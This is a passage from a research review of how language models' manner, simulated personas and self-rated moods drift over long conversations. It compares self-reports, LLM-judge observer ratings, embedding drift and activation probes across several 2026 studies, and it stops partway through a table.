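Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.1 both have gaps near zero, but Llama kept up an assistant's manner in both contexts, while Opus talked freely about its tastes in both. Ding and colleagues consider the missing shift in Opus 4.1 an important open question. Opus's score had little room to fall, since a gap can't exceed the score after filler, and this may partly explain the missing shift. It can't be the full explanation, because Nemotron Nano's score also started low and still dropped by a third of a point.

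In September 2026, the researchers added newer models, using ten of the sessions, and found that the effect persisted in some of them. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all the models, at +1.20. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of +0.16, and GPT-6 had a gap of +0.01.

Five factual questions, such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France, served as a further check. The gap was zero in 21 of the 22 models tested, and the exception, DeepSeek V3, had returned an empty answer. A real session therefore doesn't lower the score of every answer, although an answer like "56" leaves little room for differences in manner.

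The gap also depended on the kind of question. Across six models that shifted, it averaged +0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user and +0.61 for those about programming, but only +0.09 for those about identity. After hours of coding, the models still described themselves as AI systems, but they were more likely to name a favourite or claim an experience.

### An early shift that compaction leaves in place

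To find out when the shift began, Ding and colleagues measured four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers per context at each point. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but reached +0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5 reached +0.64 at step 5, and Opus 4.1 never shifted clearly. Across all 57 sessions with Sonnet 5, the gap was there at the earliest point measured and shrank slightly later.

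This pattern looks more like a response to working on a real task than a gradual change over the conversation. A reading at turn 1 of a real conversation may therefore already differ from one in an empty chat. Comparing turn 30 with turn 1 would then miss most of the shift.

Compaction made little difference to the gap, which shrank by an average of 0.03 points across the 169 compactions in the sessions. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any average change within 0.08 points as no effect, and the margin of error stayed inside that range.

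Compaction could still have briefly restored Sonnet 4.6's usual manner without being detected. In the session used to compare models, each copy after a compaction came 100 steps later. Sonnet 4.6 had first developed its shift within 25 steps, so the shift could have returned before the next measurement.

### Judges that disagree about the direction

Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions was +0.165 when Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Ding and colleagues also had judges from four other model families score them. The five averages ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. The lowest came from a GPT judge, whose scores indicated that Sonnet 5 had become slightly more assistant-like after real sessions. The combined gap across the five judges was +0.037, about 1% of the scale.

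The judges agreed more about which models shifted more. All of them placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the comparison of 23 models, the researchers had GPT-5 rescore 190 answers. Its scores matched Sonnet 4.6's on 61% of them and were within one point on 94%, and the average gap was +0.32 with either judge. The disagreement therefore matters most when the effect is small. It is unclear from the data whether Sonnet 5 shifts at all, but the gap of +1.20 in Opus 5 is far larger than the differences between judges on Sonnet 5.

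Some apparent disagreements came from having too few answers. With five answers per context, Haiku 4.5's gap was −0.20 when GPT-5 judged the answers and +0.80 when Sonnet 4.6 did. Some of GPT-5's judgements had also been cut off. With 125 answers per context and complete judgements, the gaps were +0.82 and +0.90. DeepSeek V3's gap was −1.00 at first, but about +0.5 under both judges when it was re-tested.

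The researchers also counted features of the text without using a judge: hedges such as "as an AI", personal phrases such as "I love", whether the answer committed to a named favourite, the number of dashes and paragraph breaks, and the length. Answers that the judge had scored as drifted tended to differ from the others on these counts too, so the shift is unlikely to be an artifact of the judge. The counts are weaker evidence that the scale measures personality, because the scale also rewards hedging and penalises commitment, two of the features counted.

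### What the models were responding to

When Ding and colleagues shuffled the real sessions or replaced them with unrelated ones, the scores changed by less than 0.02 on average. Scores from a fork at turn 30 should reflect that particular conversation, but in this study they mostly reflected the fact that the model had been given real work.

The size of the shift also depends heavily on the baseline. Real sessions lowered the average score by 0.20 compared with meaningless text and by 0.68 compared with an empty chat, so the meaningless text seems to account for about 0.48 of the larger figure. Meaningless text is the right baseline for testing whether content matters beyond length, while an empty chat is better for measuring how much the model at turn 30 differs from the model at the start of a conversation.

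Most of the 23 models were also continuing a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the assistant's messages, and they received those messages as if they had written them. GPT-4.1 may have started talking about its tastes because Claude's earlier messages had a more personal tone. Claude Code sessions shifted Sonnet 5 about twice as much as Codex sessions did, which fits this explanation, though the two sets of sessions differed in other ways. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how the 23 models change over their own conversations.

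The copies were not complete either. The researchers worked from recorded sessions, and the standard copy held a window of about 30,000 characters from the session. When they used full histories, the gap again stayed roughly level throughout a session. But they did not copy a live assistant with its files and tools in place, where a difference between the copy and the original would be hardest to spot.

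### The effect of changing the subject

A framing line before every test question asked the model to set the coding task aside. This line could produce the personal answers by itself, since it gives the model permission to stop working. To check, Ding and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 the five programming questions at step 8,800 with and without the line, ten times each.

After the real session, adding the line lowered the average score from 0.92 to 0.66. The answers became less assistant-like, as if the model had taken the line as an invitation to small talk. Most of the difference came from two questions. On the question about a favourite language, the score was 0.30 with the line and 1.20 without it, a change as large as the biggest shifts in the comparison of models.

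The gap changed little, though. Without the line, the average score after filler was 2.10, which gives a gap of 2.10 − 0.92 = 1.18. With the line, the gap at the same position was about 1.1. The line lowered the scores in both contexts by similar amounts, so its effect largely cancelled out.

That is a good reason to report gaps instead of single scores. A single score from asking about the favourite language after the real session would depend mainly on how the question was introduced. But the effects of the framing line and the question cancel only if they are the same in both contexts. The researchers checked this only for the framing line, in one model at one position. They couldn't check it for the question because they had no version without one.

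### A measure of manner

Ding and colleagues say they measure "behavioral register", the manner of a model's replies, rather than a latent persona. They don't assume that any hidden state has changed. In one open model, steering the activations back towards the usual assistant character did not restore the usual manner.

This limit is less damaging if a personality state is only the dispositions a model shows in a given context. The forks did measure one of those dispositions, the readiness to voice personal tastes. But it is a narrow one, and the researchers have not compared the gap with an established test of how well models follow instructions over many turns. If the chatbot helping with the letter had a gap of 0.8, the researcher could expect it to name a favourite programming language more readily than before, but she could not predict from the gap how warm its closing line to the brother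 would be.

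## Self-ratings and outside ratings over one conversation

A researcher can judge how warm a chatbot's replies are by reading them and giving them a score, called an observer rating. If someone scores the transcript of the letter conversation after turns 6, 12 and 18, the chatbot never receives a test question, so the measurement cannot contaminate the conversation or displace the state. Three related studies from 2026 collected observer ratings and self-reports at the same points in the same conversations, and the two often diverged.

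### One questionnaire in two forms

The design comes from clinical psychology. In an assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the patient fills in a questionnaire and someone who knows the patient fills in a matching one. The two accounts agree only moderately in adults with ADHD, because a relative can't see symptoms that the patient feels but doesn't show, such as restlessness.

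*Stable Personas*, published in January 2026, collected self-ratings and outside ratings of models with the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, which have a form for each. The researchers used 12 items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 36. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, played adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or received no persona.

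In 1,370 conversations of 18 turns, the model described its working day to a second model, which had instructions to ask simple open questions and offer no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the first model rated itself. Three LLM judges then filled in the observer form from the transcript, without seeing the persona prompt. The averages were:

| Persona | Self-rating at turns 6, 12, 18 | Observer rating at turns 6, 12, 18 |
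|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

For the high-intensity personas, self-ratings rose by 0.20 points while observer ratings fell by 3.50. Observer ratings fell in all seven models, with drops ranging from 1.3 points in Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 in GPT-5.1. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have reported that these personas were stable.

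At turn 6, the gap between self-ratings and observer ratings was widest for models without a persona, but by turn 18 it was slightly wider for high-intensity personas. In a companion experiment, each model wrote a single account of a working day. Models without a persona rated themselves at 14.7 on average, not far below the moderate persona's 18.5, although their accounts showed almost no symptoms and observers rated them at 2.2.

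### How far the judges can be trusted

The researchers measured agreement among the judges with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the transcripts:

ICC = σ²(transcripts) / (σ²(transcripts) + σ²(judges) + σ²(error))

The second term in the denominator accounts for judges who consistently score higher or lower than the others, and the third accounts for all remaining disagreement. The coefficient fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18.

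Part of that fall occurred because the transcripts became more alike as the strongly drawn characters faded, which shrank σ²(transcripts). Based on the published averages and spreads, this would lower the coefficient to about 0.78 even if the judges were as precise as before. The rest of the fall suggests that the later transcripts were harder to score.

The judges also used the scale very differently. Across the conversations, Claude gave the high-intensity personas an average score of 19.0, while GPT-5.1 gave them 10.0. A constant difference like this doesn't affect the measured change if the same judges score every point in the conversation. But replacing the GPT judge with a second Claude judge halfway through would have raised the three-judge average by 3 points, nearly enough to hide the whole decline.

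To check the judges, the researchers had five psychologists rate 20 of the single accounts on the same form. The psychologists' averages closely matched the judges', with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, though the uncertainty range ran from 0.57 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the judges can tell a strongly symptomatic account from a symptom-free one. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the psychologists read no late turns and a 20 is much easier to tell from a 0 than a 17.5 is from a 14.

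### Fewer symptoms or fewer chances to show them

The decline might mean that the characters faded or, as *Stable Personas* notes, that the conversations moved on to subjects where ADHD rarely shows. The paper also mentions that the bland listener gave the models little to react to, and that judges may score longer texts differently.

A change of subject could lower the judge's score even if the character stayed the same. A high-intensity persona rates itself at about 28 on the 12 items, or 2.33 points per item. If a judge gives 2.33 points to every item that the transcript bears on and 0 to the rest, evidence on seven and a half items produces a score of 17.5, and evidence on six produces 14.0. Losing evidence on one or two items would therefore account for the whole fall.

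Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested the role of the subject directly. This follow-up by the same team covers 3,952 conversations with five models, set at school or at work. Half were open conversations with a friendly listener. In the other half, fixed questions kept returning to situations where ADHD tends to show, such as a long lecture, group work and homework. The researchers put each questionnaire to a fork of the conversation. Each conversation had nine exchanges, with checks after the third, sixth and ninth. The school conversations gave these results:

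| | Open conversation, first and last check | Fixed questions, first and last check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, high-intensity persona | 27.9, 28.0 | 29.7, 29.7 |
| Observer rating, high-intensity persona | 16.0, 12.0 | 18.2, 18.1 |
| Agreement among judges, all personas | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.87, 0.84 |

The decline in observer ratings almost disappeared with the fixed questions, and the judges kept agreeing with each other. This fits the explanation that the open conversations offered fewer and fewer chances to show symptoms. It also means that the characters could still behave as described at the end, at least when someone raised the right subject.

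The comparison is flawed, though, because the persona prompt in the conversations with fixed questions also told the model to respond "in a way that is consistent with your ADHD symptoms". The steady ratings could come from that sentence, from the questions or from both. Models told only "You are a student" also looked more symptomatic with fixed questions, where observer ratings rose from 6.0 to 8.5, than in open conversation, where they stayed just under 3. Either the questions elicit symptoms from any character, or these models received the extra sentence too.

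The workplace half of the follow-up adds less new evidence than its number of conversations suggests. Averaging the results in *Stable Personas* over the five model families that appear in both papers gives the same observer ratings that the follow-up reports for high-intensity personas in open workplace conversations (17.7, 15.9 and 14.7), so the two papers probably share this data. According to the first paper, however, the judges read all the turns so far, while according to the follow-up they read only the latest three exchanges. Judges who read all the turns rate early and late replies together, which makes a late change look smaller than it is.

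### Reading the answer off the prompt

The follow-up gave its questionnaires on forks of the conversation, so the models could not have kept their self-ratings steady by copying earlier ones. They could still have relied on the persona prompt, which was in the context at every check.

One version of the prompt makes this easy to examine. It described inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity with a number out of 7: 6 for the high-intensity persona, 3 for the moderate one and 1 for the low one. A model could answer the whole questionnaire by converting that number x to the 36-point scale, as 36 × (x − 1) / 6. For this version, the conversations in *Stable Personas* gave the following averages:

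| Number in the prompt | Converted to 0–36 | Self-rating at turns 6 and 18 | Observer rating at turns 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 29.9, 29.6 | 17.3, 14.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.5, 12.5 | 9.1, 7.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2 |

The self-ratings almost exactly match the converted numbers throughout the conversation. The match was looser in the experiment with single accounts, where the moderate persona rated itself at 15.1, so models don't follow the formula strictly. But these self-ratings contain little beyond what the prompt supplied.

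Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that the models do more than copy the persona prompt. Some items share no words with the prompt, such as one about avoiding new challenges for lack of faith in one's abilities, and the models still answered them consistently. They take this as a sign that models form and maintain a general picture of the character. That is plausible, but a model that has read about ADHD can also work out a fitting answer to any item from a one-paragraph description, equally well at turn 6 and turn 18. A steady self-rating therefore shows that the model can still find and interpret the description, but not that the description still guides its replies.

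A researcher could separate these by giving the questionnaire q in three versions of the context, where s is the persona prompt and d the dialogue:

- P(r | s, q), the self-rating from the prompt alone
- P(r | s, d, q), the self-rating from the prompt and the dialogue, as in the studies
- P(r | d, q), the self-rating from the dialogue alone.

If the ratings from the first two versions match, the dialogue does not affect the rating. None of the three studies ran this comparison. Observer ratings come close to the third version, though, because the judge sees the dialogue without the prompt.

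The same problem can arise without an assigned persona. A company's system prompt might describe its assistant as warm and encouraging. At turn 30 of the letter conversation, the chatbot could base its warmth rating on that description, even if its last five replies were subdued.

### Self-ratings that do move

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found large changes in self-ratings with a different design. The researchers gave models a 60-item Big Five inventory, described a place (such as a bar) or a life event (such as a divorce), and gave the inventory again. After the description of a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60.

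However, in the second prompt, Yu and colleagues told the model to immerse itself in the situation and that the place and event "might subtly influence" its reactions. They also listed the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. A model that was only following instructions would have moved its scores away from the ones listed. The sizes of the changes reported in the paper's text are also hard to reconcile with those in its tables. The experiment included no observer ratings, so it can't show whether a model that rates itself as more anxious would also write more anxiously.

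These results are compatible with the flat self-ratings of the ADHD personas. In both cases, the ratings followed the most explicit description of the character in the context. The ADHD description stayed the same for 18 turns, while the description in the inventory experiment changed to include a divorce.

Self-ratings can also rise slightly while the persona prompt stays the same. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had models play five patients from published case reports. The models answered nine fixed questions, and after every third question they filled in a standard eating-disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. In four of the five models, the self-rating rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points between the first and last check. In the fifth, GPT OSS, it fell by 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant.

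The questions were neutral in tone, but all were about food: leftover pizza and cake on a Friday night, a work lunch, the past week's meals. Nine answers about eating may have made the character's eating problems more prominent. The models also filled in the questionnaire in the main conversation, and Haase and colleagues don't describe removing it, so contamination may also have contributed. Most of the rise came from items about restricting food. Ratings of body dissatisfaction had little room to rise because they were already near the top of the scale.

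### When both measures agree

The case reports included the patients' own questionnaire scores, which gave Haase and colleagues an outside standard that the ADHD studies lacked. The five patients averaged 3.86. In the experiment with single accounts, the models playing the patients rated themselves 5.20 on average, and the observers rated the models 5.15. One patient had scored 2.64, and the six models that played her rated themselves between 4.08 and 5.37.

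Self-ratings and observer ratings therefore agreed almost perfectly on average, and both were far too high. The models turned moderate cases into severe ones, which is a serious failure for anyone training therapists with simulated patients.

The conclusion is less clear for measuring a personality state, because the patient's score describes the patient, while the state belongs to the character the model played. If the model played an exaggerated patient, both measures may have described that character correctly. But the judges were also language models, and they may share the assumption that anyone with an eating disorder is extremely unhappy with their body. If so, they would have read severe symptoms into ambiguous passages. Agreement between the judges on individual transcripts was only 0.14 to 0.43, so the close match between the two averages is weak evidence about any single conversation.

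Self-ratings and observer ratings did not always change in the same direction during the longer conversations. When GPT 5.4 played the patients, its self-ratings rose slightly while observers scored each successive part of the conversation lower. When Gemini and DeepSeek played them, both ratings rose.

### Measuring the distance between answers

Another way to follow a character through a conversation is to ask it the same open question repeatedly and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted this from the test questions that Li and colleagues had used for instruction drift. They asked simulated clients of an advice service about their concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, and again at intervals during it. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers E(A) that represents its meaning. The drift at turn t is

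drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ the later one, and cos the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Answers with the same meaning have a cosine near 1 and a drift near 0.

This needs no rating scale or judge, and a model can't infer an open answer from its prompt as easily as a number. But the drift score doesn't measure the direction of a change. A client who has become calmer can get the same score as one who has become more desperate or one who has merely started to write longer answers. The score also treats every change as a fault. If a client arrives worried about a debt and receives good advice, a realistic character would give a calmer answer at turn 15.

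Luo and Laban used the score to compare two ways of showing a model its own conversation. One was an ordinary transcript labelled with the speakers' roles, and the other labelled each message as the model's own or its partner's. The second format reduced drift in most comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.042 for GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators found models slipping into their partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the second format. A researcher who rebuilds a conversation for a fork should therefore keep the original speaker labels, because the same words under different labels can produce a different character.

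### Assigned personas and the default character

Most of this evidence concerns characters that researchers assigned, while the chatbot helping with the letter is playing its usual self. The two may drift in opposite directions. When an ADHD persona fades, the model's replies become more like those of an ordinary assistant. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the models started as ordinary assistants, and many moved away from that.

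Some models' self-ratings also changed more without a persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gemini's self-rating with no persona rose from 12.4 to 15.6 between turns 6 and 18, while Llama's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. Rises and falls like these cancelled out, so the average across models barely changed. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only about 20 conversations per model. With the high-intensity persona, no model's self-rating moved by more than about a point.

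Haase and colleagues found even less consistent default scores. They asked four models the questions about food with no persona, and the average self-ratings ranged from 0.17 for GPT 5.4 to 5.45 for Gemini. When the same models played a healthy 25-year-old woman, all four rated themselves at 0.27 or below. The one-sentence persona determined the scores more than the models' ordinary character did.

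GPT 5.4's answers show how a self-rating and an observer rating can both be right and still disagree. The model typically wrote that it has no body, then gave a "sample response" about overeating and guilt. It rated itself 0 on the questionnaire in 47 of 50 runs, but observers rated its accounts 1.89 on average. The questionnaire measured an assistant that doesn't eat, while the observers rated a person the assistant had made up. In the ADHD study, by contrast, models without a persona rated themselves far higher than the observers did, so no fixed correction could convert one measure into the other.

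### Rating the letter conversation

An observer rating suits the default character better than a self-report because it depends on what the chatbot wrote, not on which character answers the questionnaire. A researcher could cut the letter conversation into passages of equal length, such as turns 1 to 6, 13 to 18 and 25 to 30. She would remove the turn numbers, shuffle the passages and have the same judges score them all. People would also rate a sample of the late passages.

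The judges should also be able to answer "no evidence". In the ADHD follow-up, they had to score every item from 0 to 3, even when the transcript contained nothing relevant to it. A "no evidence" option would help the researcher tell whether a score fell because the judges saw cooler replies or because they had less evidence to judge.

Even careful raters can only score the chatbot's responses to what the woman happened to bring up. If she spent turns 25 to 30 asking for shorter sentences, the chatbot had little reason to be warm, and a low warmth score would be little evidence of how it would respond to good news. The ADHD follow-up solved this problem with fixed questions, which created the same kind of occasion at every check. The researcher could do the same by forking the conversation at turns 6, 18 and 30, sending each fork a message in the woman's voice saying that her brother has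 just called, and having judges score the replies. The scores would then be comparable, although the message itself might make a subdued chatbot more cheerful.

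## What a question does to the state it asks about

When the researcher tells each fork that the brother has called, she sees how the chatbot responds to good news, but not how subdued it was just before. Martorell and Bianchi addressed this by reading models' activations both before and after a test question and comparing the readings with the models' ratings of themselves.

The researchers studied eight chat models with public weights: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. They wrote 40 of the topics to bring out a particular state, and the rest covered everyday tasks and interests.

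After every reply, the researchers asked each model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and to output only the number. They asked each question on a separate fork. They also built a linear probe for each of the four states by contrasting two system prompts, as described earlier for happy and sad. When they steered the models along the probes' directions, an LLM judge picked the intended reply in a median of 82% of comparisons. The probes also passed a check on replies written under instructions to express each state.

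### Four readings around one question

The table shows where the researchers took their readings. The two rows are identical until the second message.

| | First message | First reply | Second message | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main conversation | From the user | **Start** at its opening, **Prior** averaged over all of it | From the user | **Next** at its opening |
| Fork | The same | The same | The rating question | **Post** at its opening |

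Start, Next and Post are each the probe score at the single token that opens the model's turn. Prior is the average score over a whole reply and represents the state that a rating is supposed to measure. Next is the baseline for measuring displacement, because it differs from Post only in the latest message.

The rating comes from the same token as Post. It is a likelihood score, like the one described earlier for questionnaire items, and here it is the weighted average of the ten digits:

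rating = Σ d × P(d), for d from 0 to 9

If the rescaled probabilities at turn 3 are 0.10 for "4", 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", the rating is 0.4 + 3.5 + 1.2 = 5.10. If they are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 at turn 10, the rating is 0.2 + 2.75 + 2.4 = 5.35. The most likely answer is 5 at both turns, so someone who saw only the answers would miss the change.

That loss can be severe. In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, Llama 3B's most likely answer to the impulsivity question was the same in all 40 conversations at each of the first eight turns. Users of a closed chatbot usually see only the digit, so the ratings they get would be less informative than this study's.

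### The rating before and after the question

Over ten turns, the average rating rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The probe scores at Prior rose only for impulsivity and fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for wellbeing, interest and focus. A researcher relying on the ratings would have reported that the models were growing happier and more interested, although the probes indicated the opposite.

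Two measures can drift apart over a conversation and still agree about which moments are unusually happy. To test for this, Martorell and Bianchi fitted a model of the form

rating = β₀ + β₁ log t + β₂ z + effects of conversation and topic + noise

where t is the turn and z is the probe score in standard deviations. The term with log t absorbs the overall drift. The coefficient β₂ then gives the difference in rating that goes with a probe score one standard deviation higher, and the researchers expressed it in standard deviations of the rating.

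Depending on the state, β₂ averaged between 0.02 and 0.11 before the question (Prior) and between 0.09 and 0.33 after it (Post). Across the 32 combinations of eight models and four states, the link was positive and statistically significant in 13 before the question and 19 after it. In those significant combinations, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating before the question and 13.6% after it. These averages are higher because they exclude the other combinations. Across all 32, they were 1.0% and 8.4%.

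Start and Next each use a single token, as Post does, but the rating was about as weakly linked to them as to Prior. The difference between Prior and Post therefore does not arise because Prior averages over a reply. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply strengthened the link with Prior by at most 0.05, and no state's average exceeded 0.11.

The rating did not become a better guide to the state before the question as the conversation went on. When the researchers correlated ratings with probe scores across conversations at the same turn, the average correlation at Prior was 0.13 at the first turn and 0.09 over turns 7 to 10. At Post, it rose from 0.14 to 0.30. The earlier conversation therefore still affects what happens after the question, since otherwise its length would make no difference.

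The stronger link at Post also does not establish that the model has inspected its mood and reported it. The model computes the rating from its activations at that token, so some pattern in them has to correspond to the number it is about to give, and the wellbeing probe picks up part of this pattern.

### The size of the displacement

The researchers measured displacement by comparing Post with Next:

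displacement = (average Post − average Next) / standard deviation of Next

For example, if the wellbeing score at Next averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the score at Post averages 0.45, the displacement is (0.45 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −3.1. The median size of the displacement across the 32 combinations was 3.1. In a normal distribution, about one reading in a thousand falls that far below the average.

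The shifts varied widely around the median. Llama 3B's impulsivity score rose by only 0.2 standard deviations, while Qwen's interest score fell by 9.4. In all eight models, wellbeing and interest scores fell and impulsivity scores rose. The same question lowered focus scores in the Llama models but raised them in the three larger Gemma models.

Asking a question shifts the scores by a large amount that varies between conversations, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding back a constant. If asking about happiness lowered every wellbeing score by exactly 3 standard deviations, the order of the conversations would stay the same, but the correlations show that it changes. Start and Next, which are a whole turn apart, had a median correlation of 0.50. Post and Next had a median correlation of only 0.12, even though they share the entire conversation up to the latest message. In Gemma 27B,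 the correlation for wellbeing was −0.33, so conversations that looked happier without the question tended to look less happy after it.

A rating question displaced larger models somewhat less in both families. Averaged over the four states, the displacement fell only from about 3.8 standard deviations in the smallest Gemma model to over 3 in the largest. Today's leading models are far larger than 27 billion parameters, so these results cannot show how much a rating question displaces them.

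### Self-examination, a change of subject or a single digit

In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, asking a model about its state displaced its scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply displaced them by exactly as much. Questions about how formal the reply was, how the assistant seemed and how the user seemed had nearly the same effect, in the same average direction. In Kassam and Mendes's similar experiment on angry people, by contrast, questions about emotion had an effect that questions about technology did not.

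Self-examination is therefore unlikely to cause most of the displacement. The two remaining explanations are that these questions all interrupt the topic and that they all require a single-digit answer, while the user's real next message does neither.

The system prompts used to build the probes give a reason to suspect that the one-digit answer format affects the readings. In the March version, the prompt for a bored assistant included the instruction to "keep responses minimal", while the one for an interested assistant included "elaborate with energy". The impulsive assistant was to act with minimal deliberation, and the planning one was to work through steps and contingencies. If the later probes were built from similar prompts, they may partly measure how long and detailed the coming reply will be. A model about to output one digit would then score as bored and impulsive whatever its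 mood. The results fit this explanation, since interest fell the most of the four, by about 5 standard deviations on average, and impulsivity rose by nearly 3.

On that reading, the probe exaggerates the change in the model's mood. The question has still changed how the model will reply, since it will now write one character instead of a paragraph. Whatever moved the probe score, the rating was a poor guide to the state before the question.

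A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the subject and the answer format independently. In the letter conversation, she could put these questions to four forks:

| | Answer in one digit | Answer in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| About the letter | How formal should the letter be, from 0 to 9? | How should the letter begin? |
| About the chatbot | How happy are you, from 0 to 9? | How are you feeling? |

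If asking for a digit causes the displacement, both questions on the left will move the score and both on the right will leave it near Next. If changing the subject causes it, the two questions in the bottom row will move the score instead. The six questions in the study can't distinguish these cases because each one asked for a digit and changed the subject.

The digit might also explain part of the link between the rating and the probe at Post. A model about to answer 8 may have activations that represent "a high number" or "a favourable answer", and these may overlap with the direction for happiness. The happiness rating was only weakly linked to the wellbeing score after the length question (0.07, compared with 0.33 after its own question), but this doesn't rule out such an overlap. The model is preparing a different number at that point, so the link would also weaken if it came partly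 from the digit.

A better test would be to reverse the scale, asking the model to answer 0 if it is as happy as possible and 9 if it is as unhappy as possible. High wellbeing scores at Post should then go with low digits if the score tracks the reported mood, and with high digits if it tracks the size of the digit.

### What the rating responds to

Correlation cannot show whether the probed directions influence the rating, so Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models. They added or subtracted the rated state's direction while the model processed the conversation and answered the question, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. It moved the wrong way in two combinations; for example, steering Gemma 1B towards impulsivity lowered its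 impulsivity rating by 4.6 points.

Any strong disturbance might change a rating, so the researchers repeated the experiment in Llama 1B and 3B with 20 random directions of equal strength. The matching direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones in four of the eight cases. In each of the other four, at least seven random directions had a larger effect than the matching one. The steering results are therefore good evidence that some ratings depend on the matching direction, but not that this holds for every state in every model.

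Another experiment in Llama 3B gives the most direct evidence about displacement. The researchers steered only the text before the question, which pushed the probe score for the latest reply 9 to 16 standard deviations from normal. The ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity moved by no more than 0.04 points. Steering from the question onwards had most or all of the effect of steering throughout. The only exception was focus, whose rating moved by 0.81 points when they steered only the text before the question.

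An artificial mood of this kind does not appear in the text, however. A chatbot that has become subdued over thirty turns has increasingly subdued text in its context, and it could base a rating on that text. The experiment shows that Llama 3B's rating hardly used the steered activations from before the question, but the model might still use a mood expressed in its own replies.

The ratings also did not distinguish reliably between the four states. If the happiness rating measures happiness, it should be linked more closely to the wellbeing probe than to the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. The matching probe had the strongest link to the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and 8 would be expected if the probes were shuffled at random. In Llama 3B, the strength of the focus rating's link was 0.67 with the wellbeing score and 0.03 with the focus score.

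These mismatched links may matter because the four probes measured largely different things. The similarity between two probes' directions explained about 3% of the variation in the links. The ratings were more strongly correlated with each other than the probe scores were. For example, ratings of happiness and focus had a correlation of 0.42, while the matching scores at Prior had a correlation of −0.05. The model's ratings may all reflect one overall assessment of how well the conversation is going. People do something similar when they like a colleague and so rate both her punctuality and her judgement too highly.

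The models' ratings of the user support this explanation. When a model rated itself as happier or more focused than usual, it tended to rate the user that way too, with links of 0.27 to 0.38. For focus, the self-rating was more closely linked to the rating of the user than to the rating of "the assistant", which is the model itself. Some agreement is natural because the subject of a conversation affects both participants, but a rating that rises with the user's mood is a doubtful measure of the chatbot's own state. In the letter conversation, a 3 for cheerfulness could mainly reflect the woman's unhappiness about her brother.

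### An earlier version with the opposite conclusion

The March 2026 version of Martorell and Bianchi's paper presented numeric self-ratings as useful for tracking a model's internal states alongside probes. Its main experiments used Llama 3B in 40 conversations, with the same form of question and the same way of calculating the rating. The paper measured agreement between ratings and probe scores with the isotonic R², the share of variance explained by the best-fitting curve that never falls as the probe score rises. For Llama 8B, that share was 0.90 for wellbeing and 0.93 for interest, and the paper called the relationship nearly deterministic. In the later version, the link between rating and Prior for Llama 8B is 0.07 for wellbeing and 0.11 for interest.

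According to its methods section, the first version took the probe score from the reply before the question, to capture a state that the question had not affected. The change in conclusion therefore can't be explained by the first version reading the probe after the question. The two methods sections do differ in several ways.

The March version pooled all turns and conversations in one correlation, so ratings and scores would count as agreeing even if they only varied together across topics or rose together over time. The later version removes both effects. Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the versions, because correlations within the first turn alone ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 in the March version. The comparable average in the later version is 0.13, over more models.

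The probes also changed. The first version used the unscaled difference between the average activations for the two poles and averaged the score over five neighbouring layers. The later version scales each number by how much it varies within a pole and uses a single layer. The conversations also covered different topics, because the first set avoided subjects likely to prime a strong mood.

A third difference is how the researchers decided which probes to trust. In March, when comparing Llama models of different sizes, they dropped two combinations in which steering had moved the self-rating the wrong way. The average R² for the rest rose from 0.12 in the 1B model to 0.61 in the 8B model, which they interpreted as introspection improving with size. This reasoning is circular because it uses the self-rating to validate the probe and then the probe to validate the self-rating. The later version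 validates its probes without using ratings and finds no meaningful improvement with size in the link with Prior.

None of this obviously accounts for a fall from 0.93 to almost nothing. The figures for Llama 3B suggest one more possibility:

| State | March version, before the question | Later version, before the question | Later version, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
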